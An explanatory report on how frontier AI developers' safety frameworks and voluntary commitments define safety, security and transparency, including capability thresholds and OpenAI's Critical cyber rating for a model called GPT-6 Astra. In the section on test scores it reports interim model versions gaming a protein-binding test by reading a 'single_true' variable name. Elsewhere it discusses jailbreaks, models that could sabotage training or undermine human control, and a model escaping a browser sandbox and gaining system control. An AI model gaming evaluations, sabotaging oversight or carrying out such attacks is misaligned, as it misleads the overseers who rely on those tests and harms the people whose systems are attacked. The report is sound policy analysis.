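# How frontier AI developers define safety, security and transparency in their commitments

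## What have frontier AI developers promised, and what makes a promise testable?

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many kinds of tasks, from writing software to explaining chemistry, and people could misuse some of these abilities to do great harm. Since 2023, the developers have promised governments and the public that they will build such models safely, keep them secure and be open about how they do it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most of the developers' risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

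A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A thief targeting its developer would want the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

Developers release models with safeguards, which are measures that keep people from using a model's dangerous abilities or keep those abilities from causing harm. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes four layers of safeguards that it planned in October 2024: limits on who gets which kind of access, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring for what the classifiers miss, and quick fixes after someone finds a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should refuse). All four operate on the developer's side, so they don't restrict someone who steals the weights. Google DeepMind's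 *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) argues for guarding weights because a leak or tampering may also let someone remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its models. Most are sets of if-then rules. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that it believes calls for stronger protections. It then tests its models for that ability and strengthens the protections if a model reaches the threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation that introduced the idea, dates the first policy to September 2023 and counts twelve by December 2025.

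### Five parts of an operational definition

If a company announces only that its models are secure, the claim is too vague to be proved false. Suppose somebody copies the weights of one of its models a year later. The company can answer that it meant its current models and this was an old one, or that the thief was a foreign intelligence service, which no company could have kept out. If nobody outside the company ever learns of the theft, it doesn't have to answer at all.

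An operational definition supplies the content. The table below applies each of its five parts to that announcement. The right-hand column contains an invented promise.

| Part | Question it settles | "Our models are secure", rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which models, assets and dangers does the word take in? | The weights of every model past the company's threshold for dangerous cyber ability, released or not, on every machine that holds a copy |
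| Standard | How good is good enough? | Neither a lone employee nor a well-funded criminal group can copy them |
| Measurement | Who finds out, how and when? | Once a year an outside team, with the means of such a group and an employee's access, tries to copy them |
| Consequence | What must the company do if it falls short? | If the team succeeds, the company stops running and training the model until a new attempt fails |
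| Evidence | What do outsiders get to see? | Within sixty days the company publishes the team's name, what the team was free to try, and the result |

An outsider with no access to the company's network could still catch it breaking this promise. For example, the company might not publish the yearly result, or it might keep selling the model in the week after a failed test. An employee might also post a copy of the weights online.

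A testable promise isn't necessarily strict. A company could promise to lock its office at night and keep that promise while its model weights leaked over the internet. Fully defining a promise lets people see how little it requires, which offers some protection against weak promises but doesn't make them stricter.

Real policies are only partly testable. Google DeepMind recommends "Security level 2+" for models that reach its threshold for cyberattack ability. The number refers to a scale by RAND, a research institute, which grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker it should withstand. The plus stands for extra measures against insiders and against well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. So the policy specifies which models it covers and what standard applies to them. But Google DeepMind will also accept the risk if it "otherwise" judges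 the security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers give to similar models. Proof that the weights were protected below level 2+ would therefore not show that the company had broken its promise. Google DeepMind allows itself this leeway because AI security is a young field and it expects the concrete measures to change a good deal, but the leeway also lets the company decide what counts as secure.

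### The White House commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a joint pledge at the White House. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes the goal as "safe, secure, and transparent development of AI technology". But the three principles it lists a few lines later are safety, security and trust, and trust is a much looser term than transparency.

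The full text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, groups its eight commitments badly under those three headings. Under trust, the companies promised public reports on what their models can and cannot do, which is transparency in the ordinary sense. They also promised watermarks for AI-made images and sound, research on bias, and AI that helps with climate change and cancer. An outsider would learn nothing about how a company behaves from the last two. A promise to disclose testing procedures also concerns transparency, but it is listed under safety.

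The pledge uses "security" in two senses. The fact sheet lists "internal and external security testing" under the heading on safe products, where the word concerns harm a model could do, such as helping someone with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The full text calls this red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Under the security heading, the word mostly concerns theft of the model's weights by outsiders or staff. That heading also covers some of the first sense, because it includes rewards for people who report "unsafe behaviors".

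Of the five parts, the pledge is most complete on coverage. The companies listed what their red-teaming would cover, including biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, and a model's capacity to copy itself. They also limited the model-specific commitments to generative models more powerful than the best one the same company had already produced. This leaves an odd gap, because the company with the world's strongest model could release a slightly weaker one, still ahead of every competitor's, and those commitments would not apply to it.

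The companies' standard has few specifics. They promised insider-threat protections for model weights consistent with those for their most valuable trade secrets, so each company is judged against its own existing practices, and nobody specified which attackers the protections should stop. They also agreed to draw on independent experts and to test before major public releases, but they did not say which tests they would use, noting that evaluation was still an open area of scientific inquiry.

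The commitment on testing specifies no consequence for a bad result. A company that red-teamed a model, found that it gave real help with a nerve agent, and released it anyway with a report would have kept the commitment.

The companies promised a report for every significant new public release within scope, covering their safety evaluations (as far as they could responsibly publish them), the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The promised contents did not include how well the company protects its model weights. Outsiders could therefore check whether a report on testing existed, but they could not check the security promise unless a theft became public. The companies intended these commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

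### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Ten months later sixteen organisations, including xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They reaffirmed the White House list almost item by item and took on a different kind of obligation, under which each would publish its own safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France.

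Eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes, set out what the framework should achieve. Companies should identify, assess and manage risks, be accountable for doing so, and make their approach "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments. Accountability here means following the risk-management paragraphs and assigning people and resources to them. Security no longer has its own heading and instead appears in the paragraph on mitigations, which includes both protecting unreleased weights and changing how the model behaves as ways to limit risk. Transparency now has a heading, which it did not have in 2023.

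The Seoul commitments also changed which models were covered. The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This compares a model with those of the whole field, while the White House text compared it only with the same company's models. A company well behind the leaders would have had to report on its new best model under the 2023 pledge, but may not have to under the Seoul one. The signatories also committed to addressing "severe risks" but did not list them.

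The Seoul commitments go furthest beyond the White House commitments in stating what companies will do if risks are too high. Companies agreed to proceed only if they assess that residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below their thresholds. If no mitigation could achieve that, they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

How much this binds a company depends on the threshold at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and each signatory sets its own. It should seek input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", and explain its reasoning with examples. The company also does the measuring, and considers results from outside evaluators, again as appropriate. The signatories accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but that wording doesn't specify who should be able to make the assessment.

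In 2024 there was a case for letting companies set their own thresholds. Nobody had an agreed method for measuring such risks, and the signatories said their approaches might change because the science was still evolving. A fixed threshold set by diplomats could have been worse than one that engineers had carefully considered. But the same company sets the threshold, measures how close it is to reaching it and decides whether to stop, so a company that would rather not stop can be lenient with itself at each step.

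The companies agreed to be publicly transparent about how they carry out these commitments, except where disclosure would raise risk or reveal too much commercial information. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so.

The most testable promise in the Seoul text is to publish a framework by the summit in France, held in February 2025, because anyone can check whether a signatory did so. Ten months after that deadline, METR counted ten of the sixteen original signatories with a published framework. The six missing from its list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

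By contrast, a company can keep the promise to set thresholds without setting capability thresholds. The Seoul text also allows thresholds based on estimates of risk, on safeguards or on the setting in which people use a model. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere and Naver, both signatories, but their absence doesn't establish a breach. Two joint pledges have followed Seoul, the Joint Commitment of September 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, but most of the detail since Seoul is in the companies' own documents.

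### The companies' own frameworks

Four developers' frameworks come up most often in what follows.

| Developer | Framework | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 | April 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | April 15, 2025 |

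The other eight on METR's December 2025 list are Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework, Magic's AGI Readiness Policy, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Naver's AI Safety Framework, NVIDIA's Frontier AI Risk Assessment and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

METR also recorded which elements each of the twelve contained, and the pattern fits the five parts fairly well. All twelve included safeguards for deployed models, and eleven included protection of weights. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, without which a dangerous model can pass a weak test. METR counted an element as present however strongly or weakly it was worded, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and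 Meta have since replaced the versions it read. Meta also renamed its framework, and its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as a significantly updated and more rigorous version of the Frontier AI Framework.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, listed in the table, is older than the Seoul pledge. OpenAI first published it in December 2023 and pointed to it when reporting on its voluntary commitments for the Paris summit (OpenAI 2025). In May 2026 the company added a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to new laws in California and the EU, but wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" (OpenAI 2026). In August, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. It wrote in *Pacing model development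 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. Version 2 stayed in use, and on September 1 OpenAI applied it in *Path to Astra*, rating a model Critical for cybersecurity, the framework's top level, for the first time. At the end of September the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices.

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since September 2023, five of them in 2026, so anyone checking its conduct must first find out which version was in force at the time. The promises in the current version (2026) also differ in strength. A table lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in the next. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic undertakes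 in the first column to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its original ones. Somebody with the right access could test that promise because it sets a fixed point of comparison. In the industry column, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet that recommendation, but writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

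Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic says it made the change because if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The change affects what outsiders can hold the company to. Evidence that Anthropic had let its classifiers weaken would show that it had broken a commitment, but the industry column is only Anthropic's advice, so falling short of it would not break one.

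## Which dangers and abilities do the safety commitments cover?

In the companies' frameworks, "safety" mostly refers to a short list of very large harms. A developer can therefore follow its framework while its chatbot gives bad medical advice to thousands of people. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree on much of the list. They differ more over how bad a harm has to be to count, and over what a model must be able to do before the rules apply to it.

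### How bad a harm has to be

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses the term "catastrophic risk", which it intends in its plain meaning rather than any statutory one, and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. Google DeepMind refers to "severe" harm and, since April 2026, to a lower grade that it calls "significant". A staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, objected in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework doesn't explain how the two grades differ in practice.

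An attack that killed 5,000 people in one city would easily meet OpenAI's threshold. It is debatable whether it would meet Anthropic's definition, because a country can suffer such an attack without global systems breaking down. OpenAI's numerical threshold makes its definition easier to apply after a disaster. It helps less beforehand, because nobody can measure how many people a model will kill, so the companies also write rules about models' abilities.

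### Which dangers are on the list

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five conditions. The model's ability must have a plausible way of causing the harm, the ability must be measurable, and the harm must be of the size given above. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of around 2021. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes many slow harms that a society could notice and correct.

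OpenAI's Tracked Categories are the abilities it measures at each covered release. Because of the condition about measurement, a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for can't become a Tracked Category, however severe it might be. OpenAI can instead make it a Research Category, which it promises to study but for which it sets no High or Critical level.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
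|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | High and Critical levels | One critical level and a lower "tracked" level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research Category | Grouped with chemical and biological weapons |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High and Critical levels | One critical level |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical levels | Two critical levels |
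| Misaligned systems (models that act on aims their developer didn't intend) | One threshold | Several Research Categories | One tracked level |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Outside the framework | One critical level, marked exploratory |

Surprisingly, Anthropic's column has no entry for cyberattack. A model that could break into well-defended banks would not cross any of the company's four thresholds on that ability alone. Anthropic may still assess the danger in its Risk Reports, its periodic assessments of all its covered models together, because it commits to discussing the four listed dangers "at a minimum".

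Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind sets a level for manipulation. A model reaches that level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company calls the research nascent and expects to revise the level. OpenAI leaves out persuasion because, it says, persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing. He accepted that persuasion often needs a response from society as a whole, but didn't think this relieved OpenAI of its own responsibility.

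Companies deal with everyday harms outside their frameworks for severe risks. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind points to Google's AI Principles and wider responsibility practices. OpenAI publishes test results for everyday and severe harms together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), issued with the model on September 3, reports results for difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, and for six areas of risk to users under 18, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. These results cannot move a model across a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the same launch, lists both better protection for teenagers and the model's cyber rating among the most important facts about its safety. OpenAI therefore uses "safety" more broadly when it describes a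 product than in its framework for severe risks.

### What a model must be able to do

Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential and to use them. The threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses it if it would let this team design a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and see it through to use, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have needed.

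Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends on what a model can do and how people use it. It applies when an organisation relies heavily on a system and gives it wide access to sensitive assets, and the system is at least moderately able to act on its own and to deceive. The concern is sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The same model could be below the threshold as a public chatbot and above it once Anthropic lets it help train its successor. Anthropic expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of later models or with evidence about their safety. The remaining threshold concerns the automation of research.

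OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of its three Tracked Categories. A High model significantly increases an existing risk and must have safeguards before release. A Critical model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent and must have safeguards while it is still in development.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle for a regulated or new biological threat with no person involved |
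| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal alone |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent, or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |

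Google DeepMind defines its levels for weapons and cyberattack by the harm that would result. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. To apply this definition, someone has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how well defenders would cope and how much damage would follow. OpenAI defines its cyber levels by the feats a model can perform, which testers can check more directly. But a model could perform those feats and still do little damage, for instance because defenders used it to fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them.

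### Two models that divide the frameworks

All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons, but the same model could trigger different responses from OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, a model might be able to run a robotic laboratory and produce, with no scientist involved, a dangerous virus that governments already regulate. OpenAI would have to rate this model Critical, because its definition includes completing the engineering cycle for a regulated threat. The model would not cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, since the virus isn't new, but it would very likely cross the one for known weapons. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the protections it already has.

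OpenAI and Anthropic could classify a weaker model differently at their lower thresholds. Suppose a model can guide a science graduate through making a known chemical agent but can't help with dispersing it, which is the harder step. The model would reach OpenAI's High level, which covers helping a novice create a known threat, but not Anthropic's threshold, which covers both making and using the weapon. Google DeepMind's level concerns actors with low to medium resources, so a model useful only to the well-funded team of PhDs that Anthropic describes might not reach it.

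The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. All three have good reason to fix the comparison in the past, because if they compared each new model with last year's, every model might add only a little and none would ever cross a threshold.

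### Anthropic's test for automated research

Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress accelerated to at least double the usual rate for reasons that probably involve automation.

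"Double" is easy to misread. Anthropic illustrates it with a year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. These gains multiply, because better algorithms get more out of every chip:

- one ordinary year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective scale
- two ordinary years: 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective scale

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If an ordinary year multiplies the effective scale by g, a year at double the rate multiplies it by g². With g at 9, the threshold is an increase of about 81 times in one year. Doubling 9 to get 18 would set the threshold far too low.

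The requirement is even harder to meet if AI speeds up research but not the supply of chips. Computing power would still triple, so better algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 27 (81 ÷ 3). That is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The factors of 3 are only Anthropic's example, so the actual threshold depends on its measurements.

Anthropic also requires the new rate to be double what the company would have expected, and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to more acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough by itself, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its output.

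In July 2026 Anthropic decided that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress dried up and the total rate stayed flat or fell. Its reason was that this trend might simply continue. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement. But Anthropic also warns that AI systems at this threshold might do much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments, and that danger could arrive while total progress stayed level. Only the test about replacing staff would then detect it. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

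OpenAI's Critical level is set at a much faster pace, five times that of 2024, though a superhuman research agent would also reach it. Google DeepMind has one level for AI that makes progress "substantially" faster than in the past, with no figure given, and another for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities. If automation tripled the pace of progress and kept it there, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's threshold for speed, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the change counted as "substantially" faster. A model that replaced every researcher at four times the cost would meet Anthropic's test but probably not Google DeepMind's, which requires approximately comparable costs. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had not reached even the High level for self-improvement.

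### From test scores to "cannot rule out"

Companies use proxy tests to judge whether a model can help with a biological weapon. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI assumes that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially the kind that scientists learn by practice and seldom write down. It therefore ran four tests of laboratory problem-solving and set an "indicative threshold" for each. In three of the tests, the threshold was roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

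| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

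OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions, and a refusal may hide knowledge, so the company counts refusals as correct answers. This gave Astra the equivalent of 16 more correct answers out of 60 on the tacit knowledge test, which it would otherwise have failed. Astra therefore passed three of the four tests instead of two. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution, and wrote that laboratory studies with people might still change the conclusion. It also suspects that two of the three passed tests are close to saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them.

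OpenAI used four harder tests for the Critical level in biology, such as predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals. Astra came closest on a task about viral shells used in gene therapy, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and it fell further short on the other three. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical. It had surveyed 14 outside experts to help set three of the four thresholds, and it said that setting the thresholds was difficult.

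In another test, which OpenAI is retiring, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The testers hid from the model that only one would. Some interim versions worked this out from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true".

Solving a problem shows that a model can solve it, but a failure may only mean that the testers missed the right prompt or gave the model poor tools. OpenAI therefore calls its evaluations a lower bound on what a model can do. This means a company can't prove by testing that a model is below a threshold. It can only argue for this from tasks the model fails, and it runs out of such tasks as scores rise. It may then have to say that it "cannot rule out" the dangerous ability, even though nobody has seen the model use it.

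Company rules have moved towards this way of deciding. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require a positive argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger the rules well before a model reached the real threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels so that it gets a warning before a model could reach a critical level between assessments. Under its rules, a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when the company "cannot rule out" that the model, without extra mitigations, would significantly undermine human control.

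Caution about weapons seems right, even before there is proof of danger. But a finding of "cannot rule out" depends on the tests as much as on the model. A developer might never rule anything out because its tests are poor, or could rule out almost everything because it accepts thin arguments. The GovAI reviewer of Google DeepMind's framework called the stealth level "notably vague" because it isn't clear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

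### OpenAI's Critical rating for cyber capability

Astra passed through both stages in under a month. On August 7, OpenAI's post *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. By September 1, it had enough evidence to state that the model met the Critical level. OpenAI had first treated a released model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026.

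As part of that evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a newer version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On that version, Astra ran code of its choice much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

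Experts then led tests of Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that started when the browser opened a web file, escaped the sandbox meant to contain web pages, and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

The Critical threshold requires exploits of all severity levels in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's published examples cover one browser and one operating system, which may not count as "many", so they don't by themselves show that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI still gave Astra the more demanding rating, which required it to strengthen safeguards during development as well as before release. A critic of the framework had written in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical threshold for cyber sounded "extremely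 high" and the High one "pretty vague". Astra reached Critical less than seventeen months after OpenAI published that version of the framework.

Outside testers also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes FrontierCyber, a test on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade, Elite.

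Under OpenAI's framework, a model can also reach Critical by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a test close to this and published the results on December 1. Its network simulation, Zero Energy, imitates a company's systems. As the institute explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the simulation's designers modelled likely threats, put the design through a security review and did not plant a route in. A model therefore had to find its own.

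GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, completed the test in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed it in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, which is consistent with OpenAI rating it High and the two Astra models Critical. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. In April, the AI Security Institute had found that only one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, could finish its easier simulation, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

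These results came three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so they can support its rating but played no part in it. The test also favoured the models in some ways. The AI Security Institute switched off their cyber safeguards (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026), so the results don't describe the public versions. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Apart from the head start, these conditions are acceptable for testing an ability threshold, because OpenAI's wording concerns what a model can do before anyone restrains it.

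The same results would be less conclusive under Google DeepMind's wording, which is based on expected harm. Twelve successes against a hardened simulation with no security team on watch give no estimate of how many real attackers would obtain such a model, or how many real companies would notice them in time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result as a warning and told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

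## When do developers judge their safeguards good enough?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. The rating did not rule out a release. Under OpenAI's framework, as under Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model must decide whether its safeguards deal with the danger well enough. Each company words this standard differently, and none sets a number for it.

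### What each phrase asks for

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its staff list the plausible ways a release could lead to that harm and choose safeguards for each. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and what result it must reach. They record all this in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then advises on whether the safeguards are enough, and the company's leadership decides.

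For misuse, OpenAI's staff have to support at least one of three claims about every known route to severe harm: users can't get the dangerous help from the model, monitors would stop them before the harm grew too large, or the people with access wouldn't use it that way. OpenAI lists five other claims for a model that might cause harm by its own actions, for example that it reliably follows instructions or that it has no channel through which to do damage. These claims give the assessment a clear structure, but OpenAI's explanation of "sufficiently" is circular, because the claims must leave each route "sufficiently addressed".

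Anthropic's standard is a "strong argument" that its safeguards are good enough, and the argument has to cover threats from more people as models become more capable. For known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic limits the argument to individuals and small teams. Once a model can automate AI research, the argument should also cover teams backed by leading states and malicious insiders, including the chief executive. It should also show that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the model, even by accident, or that, for some other reason, the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

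These are recommendations for the industry, so in most cases Anthropic doesn't have to meet them before it releases a model, though it expects to for two of its four thresholds. It must still publish an analysis in each Risk Report, assessing the remaining risk, discussing whether it meets its own recommendations, and explaining whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic could therefore report that it had no strong argument and release the model anyway, if it thought the benefits were large enough.

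At Google DeepMind, an internal body decides before an external release whether the residual risk is at an "acceptable level". It can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will offer the model, how often people attempt misuse, and what other companies' models can already do. For a model at a critical level, staff must add a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. The company also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

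| Developer | Standard for misuse | What an assessor would have to show | Does failing it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Effective safeguards cover every known route to the harm | Yes, at the High and Critical levels |
| Anthropic | "Strong argument" | People with given skills and resources won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Only in special cases |
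| Google DeepMind | Residual risk at an "acceptable level" | The release adds no more than an acceptable amount to the likelihood of harm | Yes, for external releases |

Suppose testers spend 300 hours attacking a model and find one jailbreak that gets a complete answer about a nerve agent. OpenAI could still release the model if it was confident that its monitors would catch anyone who used it. Under Anthropic's recommendation, the decision would depend on whether a small team could find such a jailbreak and keep using it. Google DeepMind could also consider how many people will have access and whether a rival's model gives the same answer freely. Careful assessors could reach different decisions from this finding, even within the same company.

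### Could a company fail its own standard?

Some critics think the phrases developers use to describe adequate safeguards are too vague for a developer to fail to meet. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how much assurance its safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's announcement of the same framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), instead described "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize'" the risks.

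OpenAI's decision to release Astra partly supports the critic. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the model's safeguards as a whole sufficiently minimised the risk. It didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low. The framework gives no threshold either, because its examples of adequate safeguards cover only the High level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but hadn't done so when Astra arrived.

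Developers respond that fixed tests and fixed lists of safeguards become outdated. Anthropic used to list the controls that each future level of ability would require, and found this "overly rigid". It had also prescribed details of its testing, such as the share of computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities. It dropped these details in 2024 because new research can make a specific method obsolete. OpenAI used to rerun its ability tests on the model with safeguards in place, but by 2025 it considered this approach flawed. Such a test could mislead because a model that refuses a plainly worded question gets a low score for dangerous ability, even if a simple jailbreak would produce the answer.

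This is a good reason to change the tests often, but not to keep the pass mark private. OpenAI's staff already set a pass mark for each safeguard. If the company published these marks before testing a model, outsiders would know what counted as a failure, and the company could still set new marks for the next model. The standard does seem to have some influence inside the company, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. But outsiders couldn't tell what result would have made it wait longer.

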